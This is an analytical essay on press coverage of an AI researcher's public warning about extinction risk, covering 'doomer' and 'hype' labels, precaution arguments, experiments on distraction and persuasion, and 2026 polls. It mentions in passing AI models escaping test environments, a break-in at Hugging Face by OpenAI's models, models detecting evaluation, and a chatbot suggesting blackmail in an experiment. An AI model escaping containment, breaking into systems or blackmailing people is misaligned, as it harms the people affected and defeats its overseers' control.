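An argument can be judged by its reasons, whoever makes it, but a listener who hears testimony about something they didn't witness has to decide whether to believe the speaker. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments each side gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified judges think of each expert's competence, each expert's interests and biases, and each one's past record. The last three are about the person, so reporters who look into a researcher's job, shares and earlier predictions are collecting evidence that readers need.

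An employee's prior beliefs can affect how much evidence their warning provides. To use invented numbers, suppose an employee who sees something alarming at a lab resigns with a public warning nine times in ten, and one who sees nothing alarming does so one time in ten. The warning then multiplies the odds that something alarming happened by nine. If the employee was already convinced of the danger, and would issue a warning six times in ten even after seeing nothing new, the warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

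Goertzel's biography of Coxon is useful because, if it is right, the resignation is weaker evidence about conditions inside the labs than the first headlines suggested. But the biography, including where Coxon was in 2021, has no bearing on whether competition pushes companies to cut corners.

The same test applies to critics. Goertzel has an interest in building the machines whose development Coxon wants to slow. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", but she had exposed the industry's payments to influencers, so it would be hard to dismiss her as a friend of the AI companies.

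### What reporters could have checked

Lorenz complained that Coxon gave no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News made a similar point to readers who saw Coxon as a whistleblower. Krietzberg said Coxon had revealed nothing secret about either company and had warned about broad ideas instead of particular wrongdoing. Forlini wanted documents and the name of a project that someone could shut down.

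Much of this criticism is fair. Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", then told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Readers of the thread would probably have expected an example of irresponsible behavior, though one could argue that joining such a race is already irresponsible. Forlini also objected that Coxon proposed nothing, which is truer of the thread than of the interviews. Coxon told TIME that leading companies should at least agree not to speed up the use of powerful internal models to develop the next ones.

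Documents are also better evidence for some claims than for others. A leaked email could prove that a manager ignored a failed test, but it couldn't prove that AI will or won't escape human control in 2029. And much of what Coxon said could be checked in other ways.

| What Coxon claimed | How much it depends on his word | How a reporter could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Little, once colleagues had replied | Ask other staff for a probability and a date |
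| Senior people express more fear in private than to the press | Heavily | Interview others who took part in those conversations |
| AI models know when someone is testing them | Little | Read the labs' test reports and ask outside testers |
| Many OpenAI staff haven't thought about the stakes | Heavily | Interview a range of current and former staff |

Within a week, Coxon's seniority hardly mattered to the first claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo, and published a plan to keep building. Within hours, Evan Hubinger had said Coxon was correct, although his own estimate covered the ten years to 2036. A reporter who asked about dates would have found that Hubinger had backed Coxon's fear more clearly than the deadline.

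A vague warning pushes reporters towards the person who gives it, and Sharma's letter left them few alternatives. Coxon's case was different because his colleagues gave reporters more to report. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it is unclear whether the company is on course to produce one. Stanciuc mentioned the lack of a plan in the summary of an article published the next morning. Other reporters could have asked every frontier lab for its plan and shown the answers to independent researchers, and Coxon's career would not have affected what they found.

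## Are the labels "doomer" and "hype" fair, and what do they do?

Reporters who write about the person instead of the argument often want a short label for that person. The Information titled an article *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, Gizmodo called Coxon a "Doomlord", and Lichtenberg described his thread as an "AI doomer moment". Other commentators treated the same thread as advertising. The two complaints are somewhat at odds, because a doomer is supposed to fear AI too much, while someone who spreads hype is promoting a product.

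### From oil forums to election spending

"Doomer" is older than the public argument about AI, and its earlier uses described a mood as much as a forecast. In the 2000s, some internet forum users called themselves doomers because they expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial society. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a gloomy young man who had given up on the future.

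By June 2023 the business press was applying the "doomer" label to fears about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thought fears of extinction were overblown, and a photo caption called such fears "doomerism". Some writers use the word neutrally. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, applies it to a "small but influential community" of researchers and policy experts, including Hinton and Bengio. A few people who fear a catastrophe have embraced the vocabulary, including Liron Shapira, who named a podcast *Doom Debates*.

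In American politics, "doomer" is mostly an attack. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, super PACs (campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums) with money from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call people in AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of holding America back and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks blames AI's unpopularity on organised opponents, whom he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

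Coxon objected to the label in his first week of fame, after Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting". He told TIME that it was "kind of insane", since anyone could look up what the companies' chief executives had said in public, Gizmodo reported. That fairly answers anyone who thinks his views are eccentric, but a critic could reply that the chief executives are doomers too. Gizmodo notes that Dario Amodei's long blog posts have earned him the label. If the word covers both the head of Anthropic and a man who resigned from the company in protest, readers learn little from it about what either man wants. Some people in AI safety want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others mainly want the public to know that time may be short.

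The label "doomer" also misleads readers about probabilities, because it suggests that the person expects doom. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 12 per cent may be alarmed, but thinks it probably won't happen in that time.

Rejecting the "doomer" label doesn't mean thinking that AI is safe, either. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, signed the pause letter in March 2023 but not the extinction statement two months later (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). He uses "Doomer" for people whose forecasts he rejects, but he also told Fox Business that AI will lead to deaths and that companies can't be left to police themselves (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). The AI veteran Jerry Kaplan dismissed the doomers in an interview, then went on to discuss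 what he thinks the real risks are (Lehmann, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, 2026).

### Does a label change what people believe?

The word "doomer" may do less damage than Coxon's critics and defenders both seem to assume. In 2016 the psychologist Michael Wood published two experiments on a similar label, "conspiracy theory". In one, 150 people judged a list of claims, which Wood labelled either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". In the other, 802 people read an invented news story about political corruption, with or without the label. The label did not make people believe the claims less in either experiment. Wood suggested that overuse may have weakened the term, or that films and television have made conspiracy theories attractive.

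"Doomer" could affect readers differently from "conspiracy theory", because it describes a person rather than a claim. A researcher could test the label's effect by showing participants Hubinger's post, attributing it to "an AI researcher" for half of them and "an AI doomer" for the rest, and asking how likely they think the danger is.

Labels may matter more to politicians, who have to choose allies. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to either embrace or resist. She blames the money going to the opposing camps, but labels probably also make it easier to choose a camp without examining its claims.

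### The hype charge, step by step

The hype charge is the accusation that a warning exaggerates AI's power and so helps to sell it. Its advocates seldom set out the whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is, or soon will be, enormously powerful.
2. People who believe this are more willing to invest in AI and to buy it.
3. They are also more willing to let the leading AI companies shape the rules.
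4. Warnings of extinction therefore help to sell AI and protect the companies that lead the field.

The charge of hype was already common when the one-sentence statement came out in 2023. Columbia Journalism Review reported complaints that industry leaders were trying to sound both all-powerful and responsible. The linguist Emily Bender compared them to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, who dress up as monsters to distract people from what they are doing.

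In 2026 several critics made the charge of hype without accusing anyone of lying. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that it can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Companies seeking trillion-dollar stock market valuations need investors to believe that they own the most powerful technology in history, and Serazio asks what could be more powerful than something that can end civilisation. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also connects a claim to have built something deadly with a demand for investment.

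Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, considers speculation about what the executives believe a waste of time. She argues that talk of extinction suits them because they are likely to profit from investment both in AI and in making it safe. She also finds the timing suspicious, since the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But the test escapes of July 2026 were also recent, which is another explanation for the timing.

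Philip Ball's complaint is more about who gets to define the subject. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it. He criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make a technology must know best. The presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton defended the 10 per cent estimate on Newsnight.

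Marcus (2026) makes the strongest claim about the consequences of warning of catastrophe. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he accepts that people at the labs are sincerely afraid, and defends Coxon against false stories about his career. But he thinks a decade of such warnings has made the frontier labs richer and more powerful, and that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" after each one.

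Some of these writers, and others, use the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics, journalists and campaigners who believed companies' boasts about their products but presented them as frightening instead of wonderful. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses the word for companies that criticise themselves in order to look powerful, and counts Coxon's warning as an example. Vinsel's sense doesn't require a deliberate strategy, since critics can repeat a company's sales pitch simply because they haven't checked it.

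### Does a warning of danger advertise power?

A warning that AI could escape human control usually implies that the technology would also be commercially valuable. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". A system that could outwit everyone who tried to switch it off would have to be good at planning, persuasion and computer security, and businesses would pay for all of these.

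The link is weaker for warnings about misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers also warn about AI tools that help people design biological weapons, and that these tools don't have to be all-powerful. A chatbot that gives a terrorist good advice on growing a virus might be no better than its rivals at anything a company wants to buy.

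A dangerous product is also less attractive if its owner can't control it. An employer who hears that AI agents break out of test environments may conclude that the agents are very capable, or may decide to keep them away from the company's files. Both reactions are reasonable, so critics can't establish that the warnings are hype just by pointing out that danger sounds impressive.

### Do warnings bring in money?

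Private funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Warnings of extinction became much more common in the same year. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both, by showing investors what AI could do and researchers how fast it was improving. This is plausible, but they are mostly philosophers examining an argument and didn't measure what persuades investors. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

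Marcus gives no figures for the venture capitalists he mentions, and it would be easy to find misleading ones. The Chinese lab Z.AI raised $5 billion by selling shares and bonds on the weekend in September 2026 when several American executives called for AI development to slow down. A company can't prepare a sale that large in a day or two, so the timing isn't evidence that the warnings brought in the money.

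Share prices are a better test, though still a rough one. Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and others quickly backed him. When the markets opened on Monday, Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, fell by more than 3 per cent, and Intel, AMD and Marvell fell by 5 to 6 per cent, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. But Alphabet rose by almost 2 per cent, Microsoft by 1.6 per cent and Meta by about 1.4 per cent. At the close, Nvidia was down 3.3 per cent and AMD 4 per cent, according to The News International (2026), in *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*.

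The analyst Gil Luria explained the split to Roytburg. If progress slows, Microsoft and Google can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have, while Nvidia loses orders. On this account, some investors expected to profit from the slowdown through lower spending on AI, whereas the hype charge implies higher spending.

Other news also moved prices that day. Oil passed $108 a barrel, and investors expected the US central bank to raise interest rates. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported a 1 per cent fall in the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies. If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as far as the index (an invented figure), the index's fall would account for 2 points of their drop, leaving 1.3 points for the call for a slowdown and anything else particular to chipmakers.

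A more serious problem is that the executives had asked for a slowdown. Such a request threatens chip sales whether or not anyone believes in extinction, and a warning without one might have boosted them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the hype charge, had no public share price to show what investors thought of them.

The way companies advertise AI counts somewhat against the idea that fear sells it. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. In some, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If fear sold AI to the public, companies would probably use it in their commercials. Fear could still work on investors, who have different reasons to buy. But Cohere had attracted money from Oracle and Nvidia by June 2023, while Gomez was calling the fears overblown, so a company could evidently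 raise money without appealing to fear.

### Do warnings protect the leading companies?

Critics disagree about how talk of catastrophe is supposed to protect AI companies. In June 2023 a Nature editorial said that talk of an all-powerful machine weakens the case for regulating the industry. The super PACs complain that such talk leads to regulation, and that Anthropic would benefit. The same law can't be evidence for both complaints, but both effects are possible, since a company might escape privacy rules and also gain from safety tests that a smaller rival couldn't afford.

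Most large technology companies don't behave as if extinction warnings helped them. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects public remarks by their leaders and finds that they generally dismiss the danger. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, although his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. By 2026, OpenAI and Meta were backing groups that campaign against the people who give such warnings, which they would be unlikely to do if the warnings were good advertising. Anthropic may be an exception, because its reputation for caution could win it customers and staff.

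Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies traditionally played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is limited, because the accusation of hype depends on the idea that AI's dangers are a sign of its quality, and lung cancer was never a sign that cigarettes worked well.

They also doubt that extinction talk gave executives their influence, since rich industries have always had access to governments. That seems right, but the warnings may still have increased that influence.

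### A sincere warning can still help sales

There is good evidence that the fear of extinction predates the AI companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "demonstrably false" to call the idea a corporate publicity stunt, because people in the field had worried about it for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Companies can still benefit from a sincere, long-held fear, and Krueger conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to openparliament.ca.

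People who expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful are more likely than others to join a frontier lab, stay there and persuade investors. The same expectation also makes them more afraid. A lab could therefore fill up with people whose sincere beliefs also raise the value of their shares. Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, which is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show how his thread affected investors.

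Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, concludes that insiders are less reliable and also points to their record of failed predictions. Doubts about insiders' reliability are a reason to look for evidence from people outside the labs, but they aren't evidence that the warnings are wrong. A warning can be true even when the person giving it profits from it, as when a smoke alarm company warns about house fires.

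The charge of exaggeration is fairer in particular cases. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience of content creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. Spartz had a reason to choose the more alarming word even if it didn't help sell AI.

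### Nature's editorial and "Big bang, low bar"

Nature's 2023 editorial had the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering", compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price answered with a principle from safety engineering, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, doesn't set this out as a formula, but a simple version is easy to write. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* that has probability *p*, it is worth taking when

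*p* > *C* / *L*.

If the possible loss is a thousand times greater, the probability that justifies the same precaution is a thousand times smaller.

Price concludes from this that the side whose mistakes would do more harm has more to prove. Hospitals treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients, though most turn out to be fine, because missing one real case could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. With AI, Price argues, wrongly ignoring the danger could kill eight billion people, so those who want to dismiss it need far stronger evidence than those who want to investigate it.

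For a sense of how strong, he turns to aviation. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, and if three a year have serious accidents, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He treats this as a very generous limit for a technology that might kill everyone. Suppose a sceptic is 99 per cent sure that the arguments for catastrophe are mistaken, but would put the risk at 10 per cent if they are sound. The sceptic's overall estimate is then at least

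0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times Price's limit. A sceptic can be almost certain of being right and still have reason to support research into the danger.

One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone demand anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a billion people if you refuse. You think the threat is very unlikely to be real, but the stranger can keep raising the number of victims until the possible loss outweighs your wallet, however unlikely it is. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry when probabilities are very small, but replies that we have to rely on experts to say which threats are credible, and that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are much higher.

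That reply depends on the experts' numbers, which critics who allege hype dispute. If Ball is right that insiders have come to believe their own industry's myth, Hubinger's 10 per cent is much weaker evidence. But the AI Impacts surveys also included many researchers at universities, and their median answers were 5 or 10 per cent. Those answers are also guesses, but they are harder to explain as salesmanship.

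Price's principle also doesn't determine what to do. It strongly supports studying the danger, which takes few resources. It gives weaker support to halting AI development, which might delay new medicines and would need a much higher probability of catastrophe to justify it. The principle doesn't imply that present harms should get less attention, and Price thinks regulators have to deal with both. Experiments can test the separate question of whether talk of one reduces concern about the other.

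He also advises decision-makers to ignore the attacks on character and motives that people face when they raise alarms, unless those attacks affect the credibility of the advice. Evidence about a speaker's financial interests can affect credibility, but calling the speaker a doomer usually doesn't.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In spring 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and other industry figures blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account under the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

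If the account was genuine, the suspect knew the book, and a connection with extinction warnings is plausible. That doesn't show that the book, or any other warning, caused the attack. The book was a bestseller, so many people read the same argument and attacked nobody. A warning could still have contributed, since someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may feel entitled to use force. Judging that would require knowing what the attacker said about motive, what else was going on in the attacker's life, and whether threats against AI companies rise after prominent warnings.

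If warnings of catastrophe are incendiary, Lehane's complaint also covers more people than he may have intended, including OpenAI's own chief executive. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in September 2026 he told Fortune that AI beyond human control is "absolutely" possible. A narrower complaint about language that presents particular people as murderers would be easier to defend, but Lehane would have to say which words he meant.

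## What does the coverage do to public opinion?

Nature's editors asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, arguing in part that such talk draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk lowers concern about AI's present harms. Researchers can test whether readers respond this way by showing them frightening headlines and then asking what worries them.

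### Do headlines about extinction distract readers?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments of this kind in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered the studies, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

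One group of participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about present harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

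If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms lower than people who have read nothing. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
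| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
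| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The last column corrects for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four would have looked true by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, though only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study they also made present harms seem more plausible, the opposite of what would happen if they distracted people from those harms. Perhaps any bad news about AI makes people think worse of it in general.

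The second study gives mixed support to the hypothesis that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, perhaps because a biased hiring program looks small next to the end of humanity. But the same headlines also seemed to make people think present harms were more likely. The fall in perceived impact didn't recur in the third study, which was larger. Calculated from the published figures, the true effect there probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so there may have been a little distraction, but probably less than in the second study. Unlike in the third study, half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant rated one present harm instead of all of them.

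The distraction hypothesis is poorly supported as a claim about what readers worry about. In the third study, every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read five headlines about extinction.

But critics who talk about distraction are often thinking of editors, legislators and funders. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition, even though a reader can worry more about both. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can't show whether one topic displaces another in this way. The study by Allaham and colleagues is some evidence against this for newspapers, at least until October 2024. Existential risk appeared in less than 3 per cent of AI articles, so it can't have displaced much. Hoes and Gilardi also questioned people straight after a single set of headlines, and three years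 of such headlines could have a different effect.

### Which messages persuade people?

Campaigners usually care more about whether a message gets people to act than whether it changes a rating. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

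The four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They consider themselves part of the AI safety community and believe extinction is a real danger, so they had little reason to want this message to fail. But they also had a strategy to recommend, which is to build support for regulation through everyday worries and let the rules cover catastrophic risks as well.

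They give three reasons for the poor result: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. These are findings from general psychology, and the message test doesn't show which of them, if any, caused the result. Search data fit the overall picture better. Trippenbach and colleagues report that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the famous statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

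Coxon's thread, posted ten months after the paper came out, showed that a message about everyone dying can hold a very large audience. This makes it harder to argue that people can't bear to look at such a message, but it doesn't refute the paper, since reading a post isn't the same as being ready to write to a senator.

For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts about AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. On 28 and 29 July 2026, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

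By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, much more had come out about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The researchers replaced the three executives in the script with the story of the break-in. They report that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

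This supports Coxon's explanation for his reach, that he spoke after something had happened. But it is weak evidence, because Engagious, a research firm, gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part. The second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction and replacing an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary names no client, but the firm was looking for a convincing case for regulation. It found the arguments in its own "techno-optimistic" opposition script weak, but a company that sells AI might have written a better script.

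Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This may be the most useful result for researchers.

### What does an hour of argument do?

Headlines seldom have room for the reasons behind a claim. An audience at Harvard heard the reasons at length on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as whether language models learn human values from the human writing they train on, before the audience asked questions.

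Kestin and Soares asked the audience at a public event, both before and after it, for the probability that AI will cause extinction or something similar if companies proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer of the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The change in the median overstates how much people changed their minds. They chose among seven bands, such as "40–60%", and the median is the midpoint of the band the middle person chose, so it can move by 20 points when a few people change bands. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down.

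The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed most. Nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up. Experts may have already known the counterarguments, but two people are far too few to tell.

Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group that heard a different speaker. People who have just heard someone argue that AI is deadly may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If they left because they were unconvinced, the real effect was smaller. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93 per cent of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

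The study does suggest that argument can move people who are new to it. Nobody knows whether the change lasted until the following week.

### What did polls find after the Coxon thread?

In all of these studies, someone chose what the participants read or heard. Polls can measure opinion after people have encountered the real coverage, with its omissions.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after Coxon posted. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products.

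CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked more cautiously how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. When people had to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so by themselves. Some of the 52 per cent may also have been thinking of a catastrophe, such as an engineered disease.

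The share of people who wanted to halt AI development depended heavily on the options pollsters offered, so opposing sides could each cite an accurate figure from the same month. Politico's poll asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options. In that poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

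Comparing these results with earlier ones doesn't show how much the thread changed people's minds, because the pollsters asked different questions. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's equivalent figure in September was 73 per cent. But Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is a much lower bar than YouGov's "will cause the end of", and YouGov asked about technology in general.

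Questions that pollsters repeated show less movement. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53 per cent. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026). If September's was similar, the margin for the difference between the two polls is

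√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points,

so the true change could have been a small rise or a somewhat larger fall. The bigger change came earlier, since only 44 per cent had given this answer in April 2025. Coxon's warning was about extinction and not about daily life, however, so someone could believe every word of it and answer this question as before.

The safest conclusion from polls on the speed of AI is that most Americans already thought it was moving too fast before they had heard of Coxon. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63 per cent for February. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report 64 per cent in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Opinion seems equally steady on these figures, but 16 per cent of Pew's respondents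 said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Without the unsure, Pew's figure becomes 75 per cent (63 ÷ 84), and the public would seem to have calmed down since February.

### How a moderate risk became terror

The media amplify and distort polls about the warnings, as they do the warnings themselves. In Politico's figures, 63 per cent of Americans see at least a moderate risk. The technology site Futurism reported the same poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

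The poll measured how large people think the risk is, not how they feel about it, and someone can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it. The headline's majority also depends on the 26 per cent who chose "moderate", without whom it falls to 37 per cent. The article is milder than its headline. It begins with "some apocalyptic fears", gives the result correctly in the next paragraph and adds that 22 per cent saw little or no risk.

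Other outlets changed the poll findings less. The Express Tribune accurately wrote that a majority "see risk". International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) turned Quinnipiac's "concerned" into "Fear", although nearly half of the people it counted were only somewhat concerned. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the AP-NORC figure in its headline in almost the same words as the pollsters.

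These headlines may also affect public opinion. A headline saying that most of the country is terrified gives readers a false idea of what other people believe, which could contribute to an availability cascade.

### Liberals and conservatives

American liberals and conservatives used to be about equally worried about human extinction from AI, which was unusual for a political issue in the US. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent.

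It is unclear whether YouGov collected the 2026 answers before or after Coxon's thread, so they can't show the thread's effect. Some of the partisan divide certainly predates the thread, since Democrats were already nine points more concerned than Republicans in YouGov's early 2026 survey about technology and the end of the human race.

The size of the divide varies a good deal with the question. In the table, the first group is Democrats or 2024 Kamala Harris voters, and the second is Republicans or 2024 Donald Trump voters. The table also includes results from YouGov (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

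| View | Date of poll | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 13–15 September | 70% | 60% |
| Pause AI development | 13–15 September | 58% | 44% |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% |

The two sides are closest on whether AI is moving too fast and furthest apart on whether its risks are very serious. This could mean that many conservatives share the concern but feel it less strongly. It could also mean that the divide widened during September, but four different questions can't establish that.

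President Trump has played down the danger and opposes a slowdown, and people often take their lead from politicians they support. That might explain why conservatives didn't become more worried, but it doesn't explain as well why liberals did. A difference in coverage doesn't easily explain the gap either. Allaham and colleagues found that right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-biased ones, at least until late 2024. The Engagious groups suggest that warnings from technology executives may persuade liberals more than conservatives. If so, the gap could have widened because many of the people who spoke up in 2026 were executives.

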